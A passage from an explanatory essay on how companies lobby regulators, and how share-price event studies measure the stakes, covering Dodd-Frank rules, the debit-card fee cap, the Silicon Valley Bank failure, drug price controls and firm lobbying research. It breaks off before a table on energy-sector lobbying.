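An agency drafts a proposal, often after months of meetings with the companies the rule would affect. It publishes the proposal and invites written comments, usually for a month or more. It must respond to the comments and may change the rule before adopting it. Large rules usually take effect in stages over several years, during which companies can sue and the agency can amend the rule again.

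The Fed publishes the comments and logs of its meetings, but few outsiders read them. Lobbying records also miss most of the people involved. Daniel Carpenter and Brian Libgober identified 6,155 people who met with the Federal Reserve Board about Dodd-Frank between 2010 and 2018, and only 953 of them had registered as lobbyists (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Many of the others were lawyers, who don't have to register if they only represent clients before agencies. Spending figures like those Meng and Rode used for the climate bill would leave out much of this work. Libgober and Carpenter cite a *New York Times* report that one law firm charged about $100,000 for a 17-page letter on what counts as a bank-owned hedge fund.

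*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) reports that some companies asked for exemptions, while others wanted their competitors to face the same burden. Some preferred vague wording, which would let them negotiate with supervisors later. Many asked for more time. Delay is profitable for banks, as it is for cigarette makers, and the next Congress may be friendlier. Dodd-Frank gave regulators nine months to propose limits on bankers' bonuses. They proposed limits in 2011 and again in 2016 but never adopted a rule.

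The Volcker rule forbids banks to speculate with their own money but lets them hold securities to trade with customers, which is hard to tell apart from speculation. The 2011 proposal had an appendix of tests to distinguish the two, such as how much of a trading desk's revenue came from customers' fees. Goldman Sachs objected to the proposal's "negative presumptions", and Morgan Stanley asked the regulators to delete the appendix. The final rule of December 2013 left it out.

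Libgober and Carpenter ranked each firm's return in the hour after the announcement against its returns at ordinary times, so the 50th percentile is normal. The 30 firms that had commented on the Volcker rule averaged the 55th percentile. Firms that the regulators cited in the section on customer trading averaged the 64th, but did not differ significantly from the other commenters. Across all the Fed rules in the sample, they estimated the commenting firms' extra market value at between $3.2 billion and $7 billion.

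Private meetings seem to have helped firms more than comments did. Libgober found that firms that met with the Fed before a proposal gained tens of billions of dollars when the proposal came out, and did better than their most similar competitors that hadn't met with the Fed. Firms that only sent comments did about as well as similar firms that sent none. He suggests that meetings reach senior officials while those officials still have the most freedom to choose.

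These gains don't prove that the meetings changed the rules. A firm may take part because it already expects to do well. Regulators may also propose a tougher rule than they want so that the final one looks like a compromise, which may help it in court. By the summer of 2011, analysts had begun to expect proposals to be weakened, so share prices may already have reflected some weakening when a rule was proposed.

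### What shares did as Dodd-Frank took shape

Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro (2013), in *Financial Sector Reform After the Crisis*, compared Dodd-Frank with reforms in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They counted a development as an event only if it led the front page of a major financial newspaper, reasoning that editors pick what is new. They estimated abnormal returns for 28 banks and tracked the price of insurance against a bank's default, which should rise if a reform makes a government rescue less likely.

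Across eight events in 2010, the abnormal returns of ten large US financial firms added up to about −3 percent, and the annual cost of insuring their debt rose by more than 0.35 percentage points. The biggest news was President Obama's announcement of the Volcker rule on January 21. Over two days the ten firms' shares fell by 7.2 percent on average, but the abnormal return was only −2.0 percent and not statistically significant. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the fall in bank shares had pulled down the whole market, which would make the abnormal return understate the banks' loss. Comparing types of bank avoids this problem. Investment banks, which had more trading to lose, fell 3.4 percentage points more than commercial banks on the first day, a statistically significant difference.

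When House and Senate negotiators agreed on the final text in June, they let banks keep small stakes in hedge funds and softened a requirement to spin off derivatives trading. The firms' shares gained 2.7 percent more than the market model predicted, recovering more than two-fifths of what they had lost over the other seven events.

Delay was worth even more in Britain, where the government planned to separate banks' everyday business from their investment banking. At the end of August 2011, news that the change would wait until after the 2015 election raised British banks' shares by 9 percent over two days, after adjusting for the market's movement. The gain equaled most of what they had lost over the study's other events. The separation took effect in 2019. Germany's new procedure for winding up failing banks barely moved shares, and Switzerland's higher capital requirements mainly affected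 the cost of default insurance. The version published in 2016, *Financial Sector Reform after the Subprime Crisis*, also found the strongest effects for Dodd-Frank.

Gao, Liao and Wang (2018), in *Capital markets' assessment of the economic impact of the Dodd–Frank Act*, compared large financial institutions with small and medium-sized American ones. Large institutions lost value over the key events, and the larger and more interconnected ones lost more, but that pattern disappeared in the final phase before passage. The six biggest banks had significant losses early on and no significant reaction at the end. They concluded that investors doubted the final version would end the expectation that the biggest banks would be rescued.

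Both studies found that the early versions hurt shareholders most, but their results for lenders differ. In Gao's study, large institutions' bonds gained value, suggesting that the firms had become safer, while in Schäfer's, the cost of insuring their debt rose. *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail after the Dodd-Frank Act*, by Cyree, Whitledge and Winters, found very little reaction even among the largest banks. The evidence that shareholders lost value early on is therefore fairly credible, but the size of their losses is not well established.

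### The debit-card fee cap

When a customer pays with a debit card, the shop ultimately pays the customer's bank a fee called interchange. The fee averaged 44 cents, according to American Banker's *Surprise*. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, Senator Dick Durbin's amendment to Dodd-Frank required the Fed to keep the fee "reasonable and proportional" to the bank's cost of handling the payment.

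The amendment required the Fed to count the cost of authorizing, clearing and settling a payment and to ignore costs unrelated to any particular payment. It left unclear how to treat costs in between, such as equipment and fraud monitoring. On December 16, 2010, the Fed proposed a narrow reading and a cap of 12 cents. On June 29, 2011, it adopted a broader reading and a cap of 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, with another cent for banks that took steps against fraud. On a $40 purchase, this comes to 24 cents including the extra cent, so the fee fell by 20 cents instead of the 32 cents it would have under the proposal.

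Evans, Chang and Joyce (2015) report in *The Impact of the U.S. Debit-Card Interchange Fee Regulation on Consumer Welfare* that the final cap saved merchants more than $7 billion a year. At that rate, the weakening of the cap between December and June was worth about $4 billion a year to the banks.

Share prices moved in opposite directions on the two dates:

| | December 2010: 12 cents proposed | June 2011: 21 cents adopted |
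|---|---|---|
| Payment companies | −7% | +5% |
| Banks | Fell | Rose |
| Retailers | Rose | Fell |

The figures for payment companies, such as Visa and American Express, come from Libgober and Carpenter. The other two rows show movements relative to the market from an event study by Evans and colleagues. They combined both dates, extended the result to unlisted firms, and estimated that the cap raised merchants' value by $38 billion and lowered banks' value by $16 billion, according to Evans's article in PYMNTS, a payments trade publication.

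They used these two numbers to work out what happened to consumers. Suppose the cap moves an amount *T* from banks to merchants. Banks lose only $16 billion in value, so they must recover *T* − 16 from their customers through higher fees. Merchants keep $38 billion, so they pass on *T* − 38 to shoppers. Consumers therefore lose

(*T* − 16) − (*T* − 38) = $22 billion

and *T* drops out.

Visa had funded an earlier paper on the cap by Evans, Chang and Weichert, *Economic Analysis of Claims in Support of the "Durbin Amendment"*, so the event study's estimate should be checked against another source. Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2019) used data on card fees instead of share prices. They found that banks lost $5.5 billion a year and recovered 42 percent of it from customers, which leaves a loss of about $3.2 billion a year. After the 35 percent corporate tax of the time, and at a discount rate of 10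 percent, that annual loss is worth about $21 billion, not far from the event study's $16 billion. The event study's estimate of the merchants' gain looks high, because by the same calculation even the full $5.5 billion a year would be worth about $36 billion, unless investors expected debit payments to keep growing. Mukharlyamov and Sarin also found that merchants passed on at most 28 percent of their savings, so both studies suggest that consumers lost.

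Banks and retailers both lobbied hard over the cap on debit-card fees. American Banker points out that in 2010 banks were fighting many parts of Dodd-Frank, while retailers cared only about the card fee. By 2011 the fee had become a separate issue, and the 12-cent proposal made the banks' warnings about lost revenue more convincing. In June 2011 a bill to delay the rule got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. American Express paid the Princeton economist Robert Willig to argue that the cap would harm consumers. The Fed then decided that American Express and PayPal did not run debit-card networks, so the cap did not apply to them, although Visa and Mastercard had argued for including them.

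The Fed had its own reasons to raise the cap. *Debit Interchange Regulation* describes governors who felt bound by a narrow law. PYMNTS's *The Fed's Final Debit Rules*, written by someone who watched both Board meetings, reports a growing worry that the cap would hurt small banks and credit unions. Small banks were exempt, but at least one told the Fed it feared that card networks couldn't distinguish its customers' payments from others. This concern was reasonable, and it was also useful to the large banks, which had far more money at stake.

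Retailers sued because they thought 21 cents was too high. They won in 2013 and lost on appeal in 2014. Two appeals courts have since reached conflicting decisions on whether the Fed exceeded its authority, according to DC Journal's *The Debit Card Fee Cap Should Be a Warning*. In 2023 the Fed proposed lowering the cap from 21 cents to 14.4 because banks' costs had fallen, but it hadn't adopted the change two years later. Banks are still trying to get rid of the cap. In February, the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) promoted a study describing it as a policy that never lowered retail prices. The cap has survived a powerful industry's opposition for about 15 years, probably because large retailers gain billions from it and can pay for lawyers too.

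### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank put every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including annual stress tests and plans for an orderly failure. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed keep some requirements for banks above $100 billion. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favor. The bill also eased rules for small community banks, which have branches and political supporters in nearly every congressional district.

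Investors seem to have valued looser rules. In conference slides, Morris discusses a study that found positive returns for bank shares around events related to repealing parts of Dodd-Frank. The higher threshold most benefited about two dozen banks with assets between $50 billion and $250 billion, which gave each a good reason to lobby. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate to raise the threshold in 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets and would soon have crossed the old $50 billion threshold.

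In 2019 the Fed used the freedom the new law gave it to loosen liquidity rules for banks like Silicon Valley Bank. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $210 billion in assets. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

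In its review, published seven weeks later, the Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but also the weaker rules and the supervisors who had noticed problems without forcing the bank to fix them. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have had about 17 percent less in easily sold assets than required in February 2023, which might have led supervisors to act sooner. But the old rule assumed a far slower run than the actual one, and the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would not have tested the bank's main weakness, its exposure to rising rates. The rollback made the failure more likely, but the bank could well have failed without it.

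### The capital proposal of 2023

The failure strengthened the case for a rule that regulators were already preparing, the last part of the Basel III agreement. The rule concerned capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses before its lenders and depositors lose anything. On July 27, 2023, the Fed and two other agencies proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall and about 19 percent for the very largest. The Fed's governors approved the proposal 4 to 2.

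Suppose a bank has to hold $100 billion of capital and earns $12 billion a year, a 12 percent return. If the requirement rises to $116 billion and profit stays the same, the return falls to 10.3 percent. Shareholders lose proportionally less than that, because the extra capital makes their shares less risky. But banks often base targets and executives' pay on return on capital.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, ran television advertisements during football games warning that families would pay more for loans. It hired Eugene Scalia, a former labor secretary known for suing regulators. Outside the industry, civil rights groups said the rule's treatment of mortgages with small down payments would hurt Black and Hispanic buyers, and renewable energy developers said the rule would discourage banks from financing their projects. In March 2024 the Fed's chairman, Jerome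 Powell, told Congress to expect "broad and material changes". On September 10 Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, outlined a version that would raise capital requirements by 9 percent for the largest banks and much less for others.

The agencies never issued that version. Donald Trump won the election in November, and his choice to succeed Barr, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal. That proposal would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 19 percent, but the new package that regulators put out in March 2026 would slightly lower requirements for large banks.

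Share prices don't clearly show how much the 2023 proposal would have cost banks. The press had reported a possible increase of about 20 percent in capital requirements in early June, and Barr had described the plan in a speech on July 10, so the formal proposal contained little news. The softer version Barr later outlined should have helped banks, but JPMorgan's shares fell about 5 percent that day because an executive had warned that analysts' profit forecasts were too high. Large banks' shares rose about 11 percent the day after the 2024 election, but investors were also expecting lower taxes, more mergers and higher interest rates.

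### Lobbying or second thoughts

Regulators ask for comments to find mistakes, and some changes to the capital proposal corrected real ones. For example, the 2023 version was stricter on some mortgages than the international agreement required. But every major change in the cases above weakened the rule, and if regulators were only correcting mistakes, some rules should have become tougher. Earlier research that Libgober and Carpenter discuss also found that comments from businesses changed rules more often than comments from unions and consumer groups, and made them less strict. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, conclude from a wider review that the evidence is consistent with banks having captured their regulators.

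The timing of changes to the capital proposal helps separate the effects of lobbying from those of the election. Barr and Powell halved the planned increase while the officials who had proposed it were still in charge, so a change of government can't explain that reduction. The comments, the advertising and the threat of a lawsuit are the most likely causes, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The change from a 9 percent increase to a small cut came after the November 2024 election, and a different result would probably have prevented it.

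Several important post-2008 rules remain:

| Rule | What became of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Higher basic capital requirements (2013) | In force | Kept |
| Capital surcharge on the largest banks (2015) | In force | Kept |
| Debit-card fee cap (2011) | In force, well above the level first proposed | Diluted |
| Volcker rule (2013) | In force, loosened in 2019 and 2020 | Diluted |
| Duty to move derivatives trading out of insured banks | Congress repealed most of it in 2014 | Reversed |
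| Strict supervision above $50 billion | Threshold raised to $250 billion in 2018 | Reversed for mid-sized banks |
| Limits on bankers' bonuses | Proposed twice, never adopted | Delayed |
| Capital increase proposed in 2023 | Abandoned | Blocked |

The surcharge was costly for a handful of giant banks, so Olson's argument would have predicted strong resistance to it. But investors weren't very alarmed. Chandler Lutz found that when the Fed announced its plans for higher capital requirements in September 2014, the largest banks' shares fell, but the effect faded after three days. The timing probably mattered as well. Regulators wrote the rules that lasted best while voters and politicians still remembered the 2008 bailouts and the largest banks had few allies. By 2023 the banks could argue that new rules would hurt home buyers and wind farms, and their opponents had to defend a complicated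 formula.

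## Drug price controls that failed and drug price controls that passed

Comparing banks with cigarette makers mixes up differences between rules with differences between industries. Drug companies allow a cleaner comparison because the same industry fought several attempts to limit its prices or patents over three decades. It has also reported more federal lobbying than any other American industry since the late 1990s. President Clinton's health plan failed in 1994, and a proposal to suspend patents on COVID-19 vaccines was reduced to a minor measure. In 2022 Congress gave Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, the power to negotiate drug prices, which it still has.

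### The Clinton health plan

Bill Clinton made health care a central issue of his 1992 campaign, and in September 1993 he presented a plan to guarantee every citizen health coverage that included prescription drugs. The plan would have barred insurance premiums from growing faster than consumer prices, so insurers would have had to press drug companies for discounts. Drug companies would have paid Medicare a rebate of at least 15 percent on brand-name drugs, and more if they raised prices faster than inflation. The government could also have refused to cover a new drug if it thought the price was unreasonable.

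At first it wasn't obvious that drug companies would lose. Universal coverage would bring them more customers, and Roy Vagelos, the chief executive of Merck, supported Clinton for president. But by February 1993 he was publicly complaining about Clinton's attacks on the industry.

Ellison and Mullin (2001), in *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, followed the shares of 12 brand-name drug companies from January 19, 1992, when Clinton issued his first paper on health care, to October 4, 1993, around the plan's political high point. In those 21 months the shares lost 38 percent relative to the market, or 52 percent if the daily abnormal returns are compounded. The 52 percent figure depends on the assumption that drug shares would otherwise have beaten the market by 0.08 percent a day, their average in the two years used to estimate normal returns, which compounds to about 40 percent over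 some 430 trading days. Ellison and Mullin report a similar decline without this assumption, but 38 percent seems the safer figure.

Short event windows miss most of a loss that builds up through many small pieces of news. Suppose 50 pieces of news each lower an industry's shares by 1 percent, for a total fall of about 40 percent. If the industry's abnormal return normally varies by about 1 percent a day, none of the 50 falls stands out, and a researcher who finds 16 of the dates will measure a loss of only 15 percent. Ellison and Mullin measured the loss around 16 real events, including primaries, speeches and leaks, and found a total of 7.9 percent with one-day windows and 27.1 percent with seven-day windows.

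They then used isotonic regression to estimate when the news reached investors. This method assumes that lasting news about the plan could only lower drug shares, and finds the series that fits the daily prices most closely without ever rising. Whenever a price is higher than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no rises remain. For example, prices of 100, 97, 99 and 94 become 100, 98, 98 and 94. Large drops in the resulting series show when lasting bad news arrived.

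About a fifth of the decline in drug stocks came between March and June 1992, as Clinton secured the nomination and began talking about controlling costs. Another tenth came in the three weeks before a September speech at Merck in which he proposed limits on health spending, and more than a fifth came between his election and late January. By February 22, 1993, seven months before Clinton presented the plan, 82 percent of the loss had happened, and the shares barely moved when he presented it.

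The method dates the decline but can't prove what caused it, since it treats every recovery as noise. Ellison and Mullin therefore looked for news on the six days when drug shares moved more than 3 percent relative to the market. They could confidently connect only one of those days to health reform, and on that day the shares rose, after a report that the administration was considering voluntary agreements on costs. Their figures also imply that random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percent a day, or about 18 percent over 430 days. A 38 percent fall is probably not chance, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percent. *Pharmaceutical market impact of the early 1990's health care debate* (2001) puts the short-term loss at 22 percent of the value of 15 major firms.

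The 38 percent loss also seems too large for the plan alone to have caused it. If investors thought in October 1993 that the plan had an even chance of passing, the implied loss from certain passage would be 76 percent, which is hard to believe for companies that also sold their drugs abroad. Private insurers were already bargaining harder over prices. Companies also gave up some revenue themselves. Ellison and Catherine Wolfram found that drug makers held down their prices during the debate, and that the politically vulnerable ones held them down most.

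Congressional leaders gave up on the plan in the summer of 1994 without a vote in the full House or Senate, but it may have reduced research anyway. Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2009), in *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation*, linked each company's share-price changes around news of the plan to unexpected changes in its research spending afterward. They estimate conservatively that the plan cut research spending by about $1 billion, when the industry was spending more than $12 billion a year. The threat alone could have this effect because a new drug takes a decade or more to develop, so a company deciding whether to start has to guess what prices will be when it finishes.

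The link could also arise even if the plan had no effect, since a company whose experimental drugs are failing may see its shares fall and then cut its research. Ellison and Mullin found that generic drug makers, which do little research, lost 46 percent, not much less than the brand-name companies. They took this as weak evidence that investors expected the plan to take money from drug companies generally rather than to penalize research. But they acknowledge that generic makers are a poor comparison group, because price limits on brand-name drugs would also have lowered generic prices.

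### The vaccine patent waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments during the pandemic. More than 100 governments eventually supported the proposal. The United States opposed it until May 5, 2021, when its trade representative, Katherine Tai, said the country would support a waiver for vaccines.

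The news broke during the trading day. Moderna's shares closed about 6 percent lower, a loss of roughly $4 billion, while Pfizer's ended flat and Johnson & Johnson's lost less than half a percent. Moderna had by far the most at stake relative to its size because the vaccine was its only product. But its shares often moved 4 or 5 percent in a day, so even this fall was within their normal range.

Investors had good reasons not to sell more. The WTO works by consensus, so one member can block a decision, and Germany, home of Pfizer's partner BioNTech, objected the next day. Moderna had already promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. A factory that wanted to copy its vaccine needed Moderna's manufacturing know-how more than it needed legal permission.

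Drug companies lobbied hard against the waiver, and on June 17, 2022, WTO members agreed on a much narrower text. For five years, it let developing countries authorize companies to make patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export more of them than the normal rules allow. The agreement covered patents but not trade secrets, and members never agreed to extend it to tests and treatments. Lobbying probably helped to narrow the text, but European governments had their own doubts, and by then the world had more vaccine than it could use, which removed the urgency.

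### How Medicare got the power to negotiate

When Congress added drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it barred the government from interfering in price negotiations between drug companies and insurers. Democrats spent years trying to undo this. In 2019 the House passed H.R. 3, which would have let the government negotiate prices for up to 250 drugs a year, with a cap based on prices in other rich countries. The Congressional Budget Office expected the negotiations to save about $450 billion over ten years. The Republican Senate never took up the bill.

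Democrats won control of Congress and the White House in 2020, but they had only 50 senators plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so the industry needed to win over very few lawmakers. In September 2021 three House Democrats blocked a version of H.R. 3 in committee, and Senator Kyrsten Sinema also objected to it. Negotiators settled on a weaker plan. *The Potential Impacts of the Build Back Better Act's Drug Policies*, from the American Action Forum, an opponent of the plan, calls the impression that it was more modest "deeply flawed". But the budget office's estimate of the savings from negotiation fell to about $99 billion. By that measure, the industry had avoided more than three quarters of the cuts before it lost the vote.

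That plan stalled too, until July 27, 2022, when Senator Joe Manchin announced a deal on what became the Inflation Reduction Act. EY's *Manchin, Schumer, Biden announce climate, health, tax deal* (2022) calls the deal a surprise because Manchin had seemed to back away from a broader bill two weeks earlier. President Biden signed the law on August 16.

Congress wrote several limits into the negotiations:

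- Medicare negotiates prices for only 10 drugs in the first year, and the total reaches 60 by 2029.
- The government chooses from the drugs Medicare spends most on, and leaves out drugs that already face generic competition.
- A drug's negotiated price can take effect only after about 9 years on the market for a pill, or 13 for a biologic, a drug made from living cells.
- Drugs that treat only one rare disease are exempt.

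The July deal is a poor subject for an event study because Pfizer and Merck both published quarterly results the next morning and the bill also contained a new minimum tax on large corporations. Investors had worried for some time that the plan would be revived. Boughedda of Investing.com reported that drug shares lagged the market on May 31, after Manchin said he was negotiating again.

The official savings give a better idea of the size of the loss. After tax, and at a discount rate of 8 percent, losing $99 billion in sales, nearly all of it between 2026 and 2031, would cost shareholders about $45 billion. That is 1.5 percent of the roughly $3 trillion that the largest drug companies were together worth. If they also lost $25 billion in sales every year after 2031, the total would be about 6 percent. Even 6 percent is far less than the loss in 1992 and 1993, and it is small enough that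 it could go unnoticed in stock prices if the news came out gradually over a year.

Later events fit this estimate. When the government named the first ten drugs on August 29, 2023, most of the affected companies' shares closed higher. According to a report quoted in KFF Health News' *Medicare And Pharma May Not See Big Impact At First*, most of the drugs would face cheaper generic versions within two years of the price cuts anyway. The list also "held few surprises", according to Citeline's *First Round Of Drugs Up For Medicare Negotiation Gets Soft Landing*. Congress had written the selection rules into the law, so analysts could identify most of the likely candidates a year ahead.

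The government published the negotiated prices on August 15, 2024. The new prices cut expected 2026 spending by $7.5 billion, yet only four of the nine listed companies' shares fell, and only modestly, as Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Investors Relieved as Drug Prices Cut Less Than Expected* (2024) reports. Axios' *Investors shrug off drug price talks' effects* (2024) reports that the industry was complaining in public while "telling investors everything is fine".

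Fisher Investments' *A Look at Medicare Drug Price Negotiations and Pharma Stocks* finds that drug shares performed about as well as the market over the law's first two years. That comparison probably hides some losses, since demand for obesity drugs sent Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk shares soaring. Bristol Myers Squibb, which faces price cuts on several products (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), lost more than a third of its value, though it was also losing patent protection on other drugs.

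### The lawsuits and the rare-disease change

Merck sued in June 2023 and called Medicare's price negotiation program "tantamount to extortion". Other drug companies, the industry's trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce also sued. They argued that the government was taking the companies' property without fair payment and forcing them to sign agreements they disagreed with. A company that refuses to negotiate must pay a tax of up to 95 percent of its US sales of the drug or withdraw all its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid. Through 2025 the companies lost every ruling on the merits, mostly because judges held that selling to Medicare is voluntary.

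The industry did better in Congress. In July 2025 the Republican tax law extended the exemption to drugs that treat several rare diseases. If regulators later approve such a drug for a common disease, its waiting period starts only then. The budget office first estimated that this change would cost the government about $5 billion over ten years, and later almost $9 billion. The law did not give pills the same 13 years as biologics, a change that companies also wanted and that ITIF's *The Inflation Reduction Act Is Negotiating the United States Out of Drug* (2025) urged Congress to make.

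The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. The government has agreed on prices for 15 more drugs starting in 2027 and has chosen another 15 for 2028.

### Research after the law

The industry mainly argued that lower prices would lead to fewer new drugs. The budget office expected one fewer in the first decade and 12 fewer over the next two, as Vogel (2024) reports, while an industry-sponsored study predicted as many as 139 fewer within ten years. FREOPP's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D* estimates that the first ten negotiated prices will save $18.6 billion through 2033 and reduce the number of new drugs by less than one.

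So far, research spending has not fallen. *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* reports that research spending, investment in biotechnology and acquisitions of companies with drugs in clinical trials were all higher in the six quarters after the law passed than in the six before. Brookings' *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions* also found no evidence of a cut and, if anything, signs of an increase. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that campaigns for lower drug prices, funded the Brookings study. However, research described by Becaris Publishing found that companies ran fewer trials of drugs already on the market after the law passed, while government-funded trials did not decline.

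These findings are compatible because a company has less reason to pay for trials of new uses for a drug with only a few years left before negotiation, even if total research keeps growing. Total spending could also have grown faster without the law, which a before-and-after comparison can't show. Golec and colleagues avoided this weakness by comparing companies that lost more with companies that lost less. That would be harder here because most companies' losses were too small to measure.

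### Price deals under threat of tariffs

The Trump administration went further by threatening the companies directly. On July 31, 2025, it wrote to 17 drug makers demanding "most-favored-nation" prices, meaning that Americans would pay no more than patients in other wealthy countries. In *Taking stock of most-favored nation deals*, Kirson, Dooley and colleagues (2026) found that shares of the 16 listed companies fell that day by an average of 3.3 percent relative to what a market model predicted, and by less over two days.

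Pfizer made the first deal on September 30. Over two days the 16 companies gained 8.5 percent on average. Merck gained 13.9 percent, slightly more than Pfizer, although Merck didn't have a deal until December. Investors evidently assumed that the other companies would get similar terms, and most of the later deals barely moved share prices. By April 2026 all 17 companies had signed.

The terms were mild, mainly covering Medicaid, which already gets deep discounts, and TrumpRx, a small government website for people who buy their drugs directly. In exchange, companies got some protection from tariffs. President Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff on imported brand-name drugs only days before the Pfizer deal, so relief about tariffs probably explains part of the 8.5 percent gain and may be why it was so much larger than the loss in July. The administration has also proposed rules, not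 yet final in July 2026, that would apply foreign prices to Medicare. Kirson and colleagues think these rules could cost companies much more.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Clinton plan | Vaccine waiver | Medicare negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to shareholders | About 38% over 21 months | Moderna about 6% in a day, others little | Perhaps 2% to 6%, barely visible |
| Businesses hit | Drug makers, insurers, many employers | A few vaccine makers | Makers of older top-selling drugs |
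| Main lobbying against it | Drug makers, insurers, small businesses | Drug makers | Drug makers |
| Support | Fell from 59% to about 40% | Over 100 governments | Over 80% |
| Effect on US budget | Large new spending | None | Saved about $99 billion over ten years |
| Votes needed | 60 senators | Every WTO member | 50 senators and the vice president |
| Outcome | Blocked | Diluted | Diluted before passage, then kept, with a wider exemption |

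The proposal that cost shareholders the most failed, as one would expect if larger losses produce more resistance. But the Medicare law cost them little partly because the industry had already weakened it, so the small loss resulted from lobbying and may also be a reason the law survived.

The number of other opponents seems to have mattered more than how much drug companies stood to lose. The Clinton plan threatened health insurers, who paid for the "Harry and Louise" television commercials, in which a couple worry about losing their choice of health plan. It also threatened small businesses, which would have had to help pay for their workers' insurance. In 2022 the losses fell mainly on drug companies, which may be why they fought mostly alone.

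Public support helped but wasn't enough. *Democrats Reach Historic Reconciliation Deal that will Lower Health Care Costs*, by the campaign group Protect Our Care, cites polls in which more than 80 percent of Americans, including most Republicans, wanted Medicare to negotiate. Support was about as high in 2019, when H.R. 3 died in the Senate. The change that mattered between 2019 and 2022 was that Democrats took control of the Senate.

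Budget savings let Democrats use that control. A procedure called reconciliation allows a simple majority of the Senate to pass a bill that changes spending or taxes. The 2022 bill passed this way, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Inflation Reduction Act Includes Drug Price Restrictions, but Is Limited in Scope*. Lower Medicare prices qualified because they saved the government money, which also helped pay for the bill's climate spending. In 1993 Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat, refused to let the Clinton plan go through reconciliation, so it needed 60 votes and never had them.

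The savings also made the law harder to repeal. No Republican had voted for it, and in 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House. But they were looking for money to pay for tax cuts, and ending the negotiations would have cost about $100 billion over ten years. The industry instead got the rare-disease exemption, which cost less than a tenth as much.

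## Whether firms with more to lose lobby more

The drug industry lobbies heavily whether or not Congress is threatening its prices, so its total spending is a poor guide to how firms respond to a threat. Meng and Rode found that firms with more at stake in the Waxman-Markey climate bill spent more lobbying on it, but they studied only one bill. Other economists who have compared thousands of firms and hundreds of policies mostly find that firms lobby more on the issues that matter more to them, but that few firms lobby at all and those with the most to lose often don't start.

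### Firms that worry about politics

Most listed companies discuss their results with analysts in a conference call every quarter. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, used transcripts of 178,173 calls by 7,357 firms to measure how much political risk each firm faced. They compared political texts, such as a textbook on American politics, with nonpolitical ones to find two-word phrases typical of politics, like "public opinion". They counted how often those phrases came up near words such as "risk" or "uncertainty", and divided by the length of the call. They also measured risk separately for eight political topics, including health care and the federal budget.

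Lobbying reports list the topics a firm lobbied on, so Hassan and colleagues could check whether firms lobbied on the same risks they were discussing. When a firm's risk on a topic rose by one standard deviation, its chance of lobbying on that topic in the next quarter rose by a relative 11 percent, for example from 10 percent to about 11 percent. Nonpolitical risk did not predict lobbying. Large firms accounted for most of the response, as Olson would have expected.

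Political risk differs from expected loss because a firm may also be uncertain about a gain, such as a subsidy it hopes to get. Firms whose managers talked more optimistically about politics also spent more on lobbying. Hassan and colleagues do not claim that political risk caused the lobbying. They come closest with a test based on three budget standoffs during Barack Obama's presidency, when the risk came from politicians' failure to agree rather than from trouble in the firms' own businesses. A one-standard-deviation rise in the risk from these standoffs made a firm 2.4 percentage points more likely to lobby on the budget.

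### Firms that never start

Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 listed American firms from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10 percent lobbied at any point in that period. A firm that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before.

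Kerr and colleagues then studied how firms responded to a cut in H-1B visas, which let US companies temporarily hire skilled foreign workers such as engineers. The cap on these visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004 because an earlier increase expired, on a date Congress had set years before. They measured how much 171 large, innovative firms depended on the visas, partly from the number of applications each firm filed. The share of these firms lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2004, and firms that depended more on the visas were more likely to start lobbying.

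But all the firms that lobbied on skilled immigration in 2004 had already lobbied on something the year before. Even among the firms that depended most on skilled-worker visas, those without lobbyists almost never hired them. Of all 3,260 firms, only Nike began lobbying on skilled immigration between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

Kerr and colleagues think dependent firms stayed out because a firm new to lobbying has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business and get to know officials before it can expect results. Free riding could also explain it, since every employer would gain from a higher cap. However, some firms that hardly used the visas joined the campaign once the cap fell, and they already had lobbyists. If free riding were the main obstacle, these firms would have had the strongest reason to leave the work to others.

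In an earlier version of the study, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2011) report that how firms that already lobbied responded depended on how important the visas were to their business, not on how much they had lobbied before.

### Energy firms on both sides

Energy companies are a good test because the same policy can ruin one and enrich another. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected the lobbying reports of 559 energy firms and trade associations for 2007 and 2008. Kang sorted the biggest spenders into four groups by energy source, and the last column below divides each group's lobbying by its firms' sales:

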